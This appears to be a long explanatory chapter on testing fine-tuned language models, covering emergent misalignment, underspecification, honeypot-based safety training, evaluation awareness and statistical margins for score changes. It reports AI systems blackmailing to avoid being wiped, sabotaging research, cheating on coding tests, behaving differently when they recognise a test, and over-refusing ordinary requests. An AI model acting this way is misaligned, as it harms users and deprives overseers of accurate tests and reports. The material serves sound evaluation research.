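A set of harmless questions can also have coverage gaps. Zhang and colleagues compared A3 with a simpler method on nesting jailbreaks. The simpler method overcorrected on 8.3% of the harmless questions in the validation set, but on only 0.9% of those in the out-of-distribution test. A developer with only the out-of-distribution test would have thought overcorrection negligible.

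Averages can also make over-refusal look milder than it is. In the run on GLM-4-32B, a judge rated needless refusal in each conversation from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The model with the highest safety score averaged 1.87 and failed the gate, while the best model to pass averaged 1.05. A model would average 1.87 if it flatly refused in about one conversation in ten and behaved perfectly in the rest. The rejected model also closed 57.8% of the headroom on self-harm, against 13.3% for the accepted one. A crisis line might well prefer the rejected model, though a hospital pharmacy probably would not.

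### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change a model's character. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without any warning. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a news report on the study, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or malicious answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before training. For example, it suggested hiring a hitman to deal with a tiresome husband. El País' *Una IA entrenada para el mal sugiere matar maridos* (2026) reported a rate of 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. A coding test would have detected the insecure code but not the harmful answers to other questions.

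Two control datasets helped isolate the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues inferred that training on insecure code causes broad misalignment when the code implies bad intentions.

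The 20% figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtle errors did slightly more harm than absurd ones, and they are also the errors the hospital's reviewers are most likely to miss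 in the training data. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, and found one feature associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of such internal directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Both results suggest that bad data from a narrow domain strengthens a character the model could already produce.

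### How common the effect is, and when it stays hidden

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became more misaligned from the insecure code both times. Three others did so once. The models usually learned to write insecure code before their wider behaviour changed, so stopping early often helped. In five of the seven affected training runs, a copy saved partway through had at least 90% of the coding skill and no significant misalignment. But a developer can find such a copy only by testing outside the domain during training. One of the two large models, stopped early, still behaved much like its fully trained version when given adversarial prompts.

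The form of the data also matters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after a handful of good examples. Most of that recovery depended on the length of the answers in the training data, and the models recovered less easily once the researchers evened out the lengths. These results make emergent misalignment hard to predict for a given model and dataset, so a developer has to test for it.

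Standard questions may not be enough for that test. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not change. When the user in the prompt was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

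The gap was wider with code. A model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string. Dubiński and colleagues also revisited a dataset that had seemed harmless, in which users ask for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions mentioned preparing a class, while GPT-4o almost never did.

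Further training on good data can hide the problem in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, as measured on their test questions. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 good examples, and GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the Python prompt, compared with zero for GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

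### What a small basket of tests misses

MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval need little compute and no judge, and they catch a collapse like Llama's. They are much less useful for detecting a change of character. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out any test item from the training domain. They also tested ability with GSM8K, IFEval and ARC, a set of science questions. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. The middle column shows the rise in misbehaviour as a share of the largest possible rise.

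| Model | Rise in misbehaviour | Change on ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 57% | −6.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31% | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | +1.0 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22% | +1.3 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | −5.9 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | +0.6 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8% | +0.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | +0.2 points |

Three of the models whose behaviour clearly worsened scored slightly higher on the ability tests. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no rise in misbehaviour, so the bad answers were responsible. But each combination was trained only once, and the scores depend on LLM judges. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method reached only part of Qwen3.8-27B, so its clean result may not mean the model is resistant.

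A single score for misalignment can mislead in much the same way. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on Betley's eight questions, yet their discrimination had risen by 18% of the possible amount. Models trained on bad mathematics answers also averaged zero, but with a 31% rise in deception. Wang and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks was not broadly misaligned, but had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Developers should therefore score each kind of misbehaviour separately.

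The basket of tests also misses parts of the abilities it is supposed to cover. Chen and colleagues scored MMLU by checking which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, so a model that would refuse to answer in conversation can still get full marks. Their version of IFEval left out every item that specifies the language of the reply. The hospital's model could pass all three tests even if it could no longer write a discharge letter in Spanish.

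A better way to choose tests outside the domain is to list the cruder rules the model could have learned from the training data. For example, "refuse anything about overdoses", "ignore whatever follows the question" and "never give in" are each consistent with some of the training sets described here, and each suggests a test that would detect it. The hospital should also test the everyday tasks its staff can't do without, whether or not they resemble the training data.

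An evaluation should also test neighbouring faults, because a fix for one can worsen another. Harmful uplift got worse in 135 of the 340 models that Chen and colleagues scored in the GLM run, while concealing uncertainty got worse in only six. Most of these declines were small, and the gate against significant ones rejected just two models. But that run was designed to improve all ten categories together, a protection that is missing when a developer trains against only one fault.

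To check for changes of character, the hospital could ask the model broad questions in two versions, one plain and one with the wording or format of the model's training data. A second model, trained on the same prompts with answers known to be good, would help separate the effect of bad answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Choosing the questions may also come to involve less guesswork, because Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

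## Why a higher score may not carry over to new situations

A crude rule such as "refuse anything about overdoses" can remain after fine-tuning because it gives the right answer on every training example. Testing can miss it too, because if two rules give the same answer to every item in an evaluation set, the score can't show which one the model has learned. The developer finds out only when a situation comes up where the two rules give different answers.

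Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its model to advise on doses of a drug that the kidneys clear. Patients with poor kidney function need a lower dose. In the hospital's 200 test questions, every patient with poor kidney function happens to be over 75, and every other patient is younger. One training run produces a model that checks the kidney results, and another produces a model that uses age instead.

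| Patient | In the test? | Correct dose | Model that checks kidneys | Model that goes by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80, poor kidneys | Yes | Low | Low | Low |
| Aged 45, healthy kidneys | Yes | Full | Full | Full |
| Aged 45, poor kidneys | No | Low | Low | Full |
| Aged 80, healthy kidneys | No | Full | Full | Low |

Both models score 100% on the test, which omits two kinds of patient. If each kind makes up a tenth of the patients on the wards, the model that doses by age gets one dose in five wrong, and half of its mistakes are overdoses. More questions from the same source would not show the difference between the models, but a question about a 45-year-old with kidney failure probably would.

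### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) traced many failures in real use to what they call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The model the developer gets then depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that sets details like the order of the training examples.

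Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate *β* and the average number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*. A forecaster can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not *β* or *D* separately. For example, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does *β* = 1.2 with *D* = 1. The two forecasts fit the first weeks equally well, but in a city of a million people, the first peaks at about 300,000 people infected at once and the second at about 15,000. To choose between them, the forecaster needs a different kind of evidence, such as a study of how long patients stay infectious.

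Using real data, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a genetic score that predicts eye pressure. The versions differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic variants they used. All 1,000 did about equally well on British people, whose data had been used for training. Performance varied far more on people the researchers classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between the versions' results in the two groups was only 0.135. Picking the version that did best on the British test was therefore almost no help in finding one that did well on the non-British group.

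Underspecification differs from a shortcut that improves the training score. Some image models for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The ink did predict cancer in the training images, so any model that ignored it would have scored lower. In the kidney example, the better and worse models score equally well, so training doesn't favour the better one. A developer can often tell which problem they have by training several copies with different random seeds and giving them a stress test, which checks for one particular weakness. If every copy fails in the same way, the shortcut probably improves the training score. If some copies pass, the training data fit both kinds of model, and the developer can at least keep a copy that passed.

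A stress test can be as small as changing only the patient's age in one question and seeing whether the recommended dose changes. The hospital could also report results separately for younger and older patients, or collect questions from another hospital.

The systems in the 2020 paper were much simpler than today's language models, but fine-tuned language models have shown the same pattern. Chen and colleagues trained a model against one prompt-injection benchmark, and it got worse on another. A study at Anthropic shows in more detail what can happen when training data resemble the test too closely.

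### Training on scenarios like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is about stopping Claude models from misbehaving in honeypots, which are staged temptations. In one of the three honeypots, an AI agent handling a company's email discovers that the man in charge of wiping it is having an affair, and it can blackmail him to save itself. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers attribute the misbehaviour mainly to a gap in Claude's earlier safety training, which was almost entirely ordinary chat and had no examples of a model using tools.

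The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots used in the test, and trained the model only on transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. They then generated better answers to the same kind of scenario by adding an instruction, for example to be transparent and leave final decisions to people. These answers were more likely to explain the ethical reasons for the choice. The researchers deleted the instruction before training the model on them. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour over the three honeypots for Claude Sonnet 4. A token is a word or part of a word.

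| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant resists and gives better reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| "Difficult advice" | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second and third rows, the assistant always does the right thing, so the large difference between their results must come from how it answers. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Results were similar when every dataset had the same number of transcripts, but the added instructions could also have changed other features of the answers.

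The "difficult advice" data are quite different from the honeypots. A user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, while the assistant has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to shut down without human approval. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on the largest set of honeypot-like scenarios, with about 1/28 as many tokens.

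The advice data differed from the test, but that alone did not make them effective. In the last step of producing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added data.

Training on honeypot-like scenarios lowered the honeypot scores but did not reduce misalignment in a broader automated audit that the researchers had kept out of training. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall audit score of the experimental models. Among released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the honeypot-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Those two models differ in many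 other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

In another experiment, a variant of the research-sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. Some of its good behaviour evidently depended on the character of Claude, and a honeypot test that always used that name would not have revealed this.

### How training can spoil a detector

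Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations similar to those in a test can make the test worse at finding problems. In one honeypot scenario, Claude sees emails about an engineer's affair and could use them for blackmail. Claude is unlikely to receive many such emails in real use, but the test is useful because blackmail there suggests a wider willingness to do harm. If training removes the blackmail but leaves that willingness, the test no longer detects the problem.

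As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose half of a developer's models have a broad fault. The honeypot test catches 90% of the faulty models and wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones, so a model that passes has about a 10% chance of being faulty. Now suppose the developer trains every model on similar honeypots, so that only 20% of the faulty ones still fail, but the broad fault remains. A model that passes now has a 46% chance of being faulty, only slightly lower than the 50% chance before testing.

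This matters less when the fault is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, think it is sensible to train directly against a specific jailbreak. The hospital could train on examples very close to its test of whether discharge letters follow the required layout, because the layout is all it wants to change. It should be more careful about doing this with a test that gives the model an incentive to hide a prescribing error, since a failure there would probably be a sign of a wider problem.

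The study's coverage is also limited, because Anthropic used its own audit to test its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. Kutasov and colleagues say the audit covers a finite set of faults and that a score of 0% on the honeypots does not guarantee safety in other situations.

### Training good traits in several domains

If narrow training on bad answers can make a model broadly worse, training on good behaviour might make it broadly better. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a June 2026 OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, tested this idea with 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations that each called for one of these traits in one of 12 domains, such as health, law, education or engineering. Each came with criteria for a good answer. In one conversation,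 a user asks whether a medical study the model cited earlier exists, and a good answer withdraws the claim and invents no new citations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run with these conversations. A baseline model had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. On new conversations of the same kind, covering seven of the traits, the trait-trained model averaged 0.607 and the baseline averaged 0.406. The researchers then compared the models on 53 tests built independently of the training data, and trained three more versions to find out where the gains came from.

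| What filled the 5% | Tested on | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All traits and domains | 53 independent tests | 44 better (30 significantly), 3 significantly worse, average gain 9.1 points |
| Health conversations only | 19 tests outside health | 17 better (14 significantly), 1 significantly worse, average gain 11.3 points |
| All domains except health and science | Health and mental-health tests | Gains similar to those of the full version |
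| The full set, but rewarding general helpfulness | 10 representative tests | No significant gain |

The last row suggests that the reward produced the gains, since the same conversations produced none when the reward was for general helpfulness. The health-only version gives the strongest evidence that good behaviour can spread to other domains. On a test with impossible coding tasks, it scored 0.400 for not cheating, compared with 0.136 for the baseline, although its extra training covered only health. On a test of general misalignment, though, its gain of 3.7 points could have been due to chance.

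The trait-trained model's average score also fell less than the baseline's under hostile prompts. The researchers instructed both models to play a careless medical adviser and scored them on five health and mental-health tests. The baseline's average fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336.

### How different the tests were

The 53 tests use different questions, formats and graders from the training data, and many come from other researchers, but the behaviours they measure are much closer to the training. One of the 15 traits is pursuing a goal without quietly breaking the rules that make the task legitimate, which nearly describes not cheating on a coding test. Another is truthfulness, and many of the tests measure deception. The health-only version was therefore tested in a new domain, but not on an entirely new kind of good behaviour.

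Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and consider it part of their hypothesis. If a few underlying tendencies govern most aligned behaviour, training those tendencies should improve scores on many tests at once. Their evidence for such tendencies is modest. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment tests, the average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107, so a model's rank on one test usually does little to predict its rank on another.

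Refusals account for part of the improvement. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chat, the refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. To remove this effect, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores only on prompts that neither model refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, with an average gain of 11 points.

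However, seven of those 20 tests use the same kind of conversation as the training. On the other 13, the average gain was about 6 points. On five of those 13, including tests of scheming and deception, the score rose by less than 2 points or fell slightly. Refusing can be the right response on such tests, so not all of the missing gains are false. But for a developer who wanted a model that stays honest while still doing the task, the improvement is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

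The error bars in the study's charts reflect variation between test questions. They do not show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training with another random seed, variation that D'Amour and colleagues found so important.

### When a method has to carry over

Developers want to know whether a fine-tuned model behaves well in new situations, and also whether a training method that worked once will work again on other data or another model. In an April 2026 experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested the second question on methods devised by AI agents. They asked nine agents to find the best way to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

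The main task was to judge which of two chat answers was better. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights and the strong student was another with 4 billion. Wen and colleagues measured success as the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible student score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers, and the gap is the difference between that score and the teacher's. A result of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

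The researchers then tried the agents' two best methods on new tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code. The second method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the results in code worse. It relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

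A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, gave an improvement of 0.5 points, which was within the margin of error. Wen and colleagues report that this trial used a different method from the one that reached 97%, although Anthropic's summary says it used the most effective method. The four results therefore do not all come from one method. The method used in the trial had recovered 78% of the gap on the chat task, and the researchers suspect it failed on Sonnet 4 because their way of drawing out the large model's own preferences was too crude. The trial shows that a good result on small models may not carry over, but it does not show how the 97% method would have performed.

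The experiment also showed that a common kind of out-of-distribution test can miss shortcuts. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually the right one. On code, an agent sorted the solutions by which language model had apparently written them, because some of those models were right more often than others. Neither shortcut requires the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had set aside harder problems as an out-of-distribution test, but the shortcuts worked on those too, because the researchers had assembled those problems in the same way as the original ones.

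Even the 97% comes from a test that was no longer fully independent. The agents could submit answers and see their score as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues concede turned the test set into a validation set. For example, agents could train with many random seeds, keep the model that happened to score best and use it to train the next one. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence because the agents devised the two methods without working on those datasets.

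### When the model recognises the test

A model may also do better on tests than in use because it can tell the two apart. Such an evaluation-aware model could give a test patient the right dose and a real patient the wrong one, even if the two were identical in every medical respect. The model that goes by age, by contrast, fails on the wards only because the patients there are different. Testing on new topics and formats doesn't help much with evaluation awareness if every new question still looks like a test.

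Recent models can often tell tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mix of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether a conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. A model's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models.

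These figures measure an ability that the researchers deliberately drew out with the questions that worked best for each model. They don't show how often a model considers whether it is being tested when nobody asks. Researchers can look for this in a model's written reasoning, although a model may recognise a test without writing so. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. Anthropic also trained Sonnet 4.5 on honeypot-like scenarios, which present staged temptations. Perhaps this training taught it to recognise such scenarios, but neither finding establishes a connection.

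It is less clear how much this recognition changes behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* cites several experiments in which the model's safety-related behaviour changed when researchers adjusted the internal activity linked to awareness of testing. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the abilities to recognise a test, act on that recognition and control it vary independently. A high detection score is therefore a reason to doubt a good test result, but it does not show that the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

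Conversely, a model may behave worse in a simulation than in real use because it has worked out that nobody will be harmed. Either way, the developer can't be sure what the score means. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

One precaution is to use prompts from real conversations, as 16 of OpenAI's 53 tests did. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 14 of those 16, which Jagadeesh and colleagues reasonably take as evidence that the improvement is not confined to artificial questions. But the average gain was 3.6 points on these tests and about 11.5 points on the other 37, calculated from the reported figures. Evaluation awareness could explain some of the difference, but so could the choice of behaviours or less room for improvement.

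### Which held-out test supports which claim

A test can be called "out-of-distribution" whether it differs from the training data a little or a lot. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post by a former neural-network researcher, illustrates this with a model that learns to recognise forks. A familiar fork from a slightly new angle is an easy test. A fork with six tines is harder if the training forks had three to five, and a wooden one with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is harder still. The developer has to decide which differences matter for the claim they want to make.

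For the hospital's model, which is supposed to check kidney function before recommending a dose, four kinds of test would support different claims.

| Held-out test | Example | What success supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items | More questions from the same source | The model has not just memorised particular questions | It may follow any rule that works throughout that source, such as going by age |
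| New scenario | A 45-year-old with kidney failure | The model handles more of the situations in the domain | It may check the kidneys only when an exam-style question mentions them |
| New format | The model has to look up the kidney results during a long conversation | The behaviour does not depend on how the question is put | It may not extend to other drugs or kinds of decision |
| New domain | A legal question that turns on a date in the client's file | The model has learned a general habit of checking records | Other good habits may be missing |

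None of the four kinds is always a stricter test than the others. A shortcut can still work in a new domain if the test keeps the old format, and in the study by Wen and colleagues, making the mathematics problems harder did not affect the shortcut. Whether a test targets the cruder rule that might explain the score matters more than which kind it is. For example, one change to the patient's age tests the kidney model better than many questions about tax law.

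The claim also determines how much a failure matters. If the hospital says only that its model gives better advice on doses, a poor result on younger patients counts against that claim, while one on legal questions does not. OpenAI made a much broader claim about its trait training, so it needed tests far outside health, and each significant decline on those tests counts against its claim.

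## How much a measured gain can prove

Even if the hospital's test questions are a fair sample of everything its doctors ask, a rise in the score can mislead. A different sample could give a different score, and a second training run would produce a somewhat different model. The hospital may also have picked the luckiest of many attempts, or relied on a judge that makes mistakes. It can estimate the size of each of these errors, and a gain means little unless it is clearly larger than they are.

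### The margin of error on a score

The standard error of a pass rate is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate the model would achieve on an unlimited supply of similar items. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent items,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. The pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If developers repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a score of 70% on 200 items, the standard error is 3.2 points and the interval is about ±6.4 points. Halving the interval requires four times as many items.

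The capability gate in the August 2026 study of automated researchers uses these intervals. It tests each fine-tuned model on 300 items from MMLU and 200 each from GSM8K and IFEval, and rejects the model only if its whole interval on one of them lies below the untrained model's. When both intervals are ±6.4 points, the score must fall by about 12.7 points before the gate rejects the model. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points, and write that passing the gate rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged. They kept the tests small so that the gate could check every submitted model within minutes.

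Waiting until two intervals no longer overlap before concluding that there was harm is a stricter test than statisticians usually apply. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is 4.6 points. A fall of 9 points would already be significant at the usual 5% level. If nothing had really changed, chance would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

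### Comparing the answers item by item

Both models answer the same questions, but the gate doesn't use this fact. Suppose that after fine-tuning, 20 of the hospital's 200 answers change from right to wrong and 8 change from wrong to right. The score falls from 70% to 64%, but the model still passes the gate easily.

An exact McNemar test uses only the 28 answers that changed. If fine-tuning had no overall effect on accuracy, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In 28 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 comes up about 3.6% of the time, so the p-value is 0.036 and the loss is significant.

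The same counts also give an interval for the size of the loss. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) applies the following formula to gains from fine-tuning, where *b* answers turn wrong and *c* turn right:

standard error of the change = √(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)² / *n*) / *n*

When the hospital compares the two models question by question, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 11.1 points to a loss of 0.9. If the hospital treated the two scores as independent, the interval would run from a loss of 15.2 points to a gain of 3.2. The question-by-question comparison requires only a record of which questions each model got right. It narrows the interval most when the two models tend to miss the same questions, as a model and its fine-tuned version usually do.

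Comparing results item by item would probably have changed whether some methods passed the gate. Five of the ten methods reported in the August study lowered IFEval scores by 9.5 to 12 points, and all five passed. On 200 items, a 9.5-point drop is a net loss of 19 correct answers. That loss would be significant in a paired test unless fine-tuning had changed the result on nearly half of the items, which is about how often two models with unrelated results would be expected to differ.

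A more sensitive gate also rejects more harmless methods. If a gate uses three tests, each with a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a loss, it would reject about 7% of the methods that did no damage. That seems acceptable when the hospital is checking the one model it plans to use. In a search through hundreds of methods, a less sensitive gate is easier to defend, as long as someone checks the chosen method more carefully afterwards.

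### "No significant loss" and "no important loss"

A gate that passes every model not shown to be worse becomes more lenient as the test gets smaller. With ten questions, almost any model would pass. In a non-inferiority test, the starting assumption is instead that the new model is unacceptably worse, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) puts it, and the model passes only if the data refute this.

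The developer must first state a margin, the largest loss that would not matter in practice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) requires developers to set it before they see the data. The new model passes if the 95% interval for its loss falls within the margin. The table applies a five-point margin to four invented results.

| Items | Turned wrong | Turned right | Change in points (95% interval) | Significant loss? | Non-inferior? |
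|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 8 | −6.0 (−11.1 to −0.9) | Yes | No |
| 200 | 10 | 8 | −1.0 (−5.2 to +3.2) | No | No |
| 200 | 6 | 5 | −0.5 (−3.7 to +2.7) | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 60 | 30 | −1.5 (−2.4 to −0.6) | Yes | Yes |

A report would say that the model with 10 answers turned wrong and 8 turned right showed no significant loss, although the data are compatible with a loss of more than five points. If fine-tuning changes 9% of the answers but leaves overall accuracy the same, the hospital needs about 380 items for a 90% chance of ruling out a five-point loss. It needs about 2,400 to have the same chance of ruling out a two-point loss.

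The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, and a wide margin makes the test easier to pass. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports significant differences between the two languages for four models. It still classes these models' scores in the two languages as equivalent, because the differences are at most 4.8 points and its margin is 10. That margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but a hospital would probably not accept a 4.8-point loss on drug doses.

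When the margin is chosen also matters. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether compressed coding models are non-inferior, with a margin of three points on 542 tasks, and states that its authors chose the margin after seeing the data. The p-value was 0.051 for two model sizes, and a slightly wider margin would have made both pass, so readers have to trust that nobody adjusted it to suit the results.

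A lenient gate is a bigger problem when a search favors models that only just pass it. In the run on Qwen2.5-72B, Chen and colleagues set the limit for needless refusal at 1.005, on the judge's scale where 1 is best. The winning model averaged 1.015, over the limit, but passed because its interval began at 1.004. In the run on GLM-4-32B, the lower end of the winner's interval equaled the limit. Models that refuse more tend to score higher on safety, so a search among hundreds of them will tend to pick one that refuses as much as the gate's allowance for uncertainty permits.

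### Items that share a source

The formulas so far assume independent questions. If the hospital writes five questions about each of 40 patients, a model that misreads one patient's notes may get all five wrong. If results for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 questions carry only as much information as 67 independent ones, and the interval widens from ±6.4 to ±11 points. If all five results for each patient always agreed, the 200 questions would carry only as much information as 40, and the interval would be ±14 points.

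Miller measured how shared passages affect the standard error of Anthropic's models' scores on real tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he allowed for the shared passages. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the standard error rose by just a tenth.

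Machine-written tests are especially prone to this problem because a generator can turn one idea into many questions. The out-of-distribution test of A3, the system that starts from a single bad example, had roughly 200 to 240 questions, but they probably came from only five or six hypotheses. The 5.3% failure rate for flattery is therefore much less certain than it would be if the questions were independent.

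Chen and colleagues guard against this by counting underlying scenarios instead of the rows generated from them. They required at least 25 scenarios per benchmark, though their average benchmark was much larger. That minimum is low, since a score near 50% on 25 scenarios has an interval of about ±20 points.

### What a second training run would show

Confidence intervals over test items don't cover the variation between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks and built five more training sets trying to explain small differences in accuracy between training recipes. Then they repeated one recipe three times, changing only the random seed, and the models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

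Three runs of the same recipe differed by up to 7.7 points, more than any difference Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been trying to explain. They had assumed that repeating a recipe would give the same score. For a benchmark of that size, the sampling error from the choice of test items is about ±3.4 points, and they estimate that the variation from training was about twice as large. In the lowest-scoring run, the model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. They suggest that about one run in three may fail this way, but three runs are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

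To compare two recipes fairly, a developer has to train each several times. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference between the recipes, then for a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level,

runs per recipe ≈ 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting the largest difference Kirouane and Petrocheilos had seen, 6.3 points, takes about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes about 40. They didn't have the resources to do that many runs in either case.

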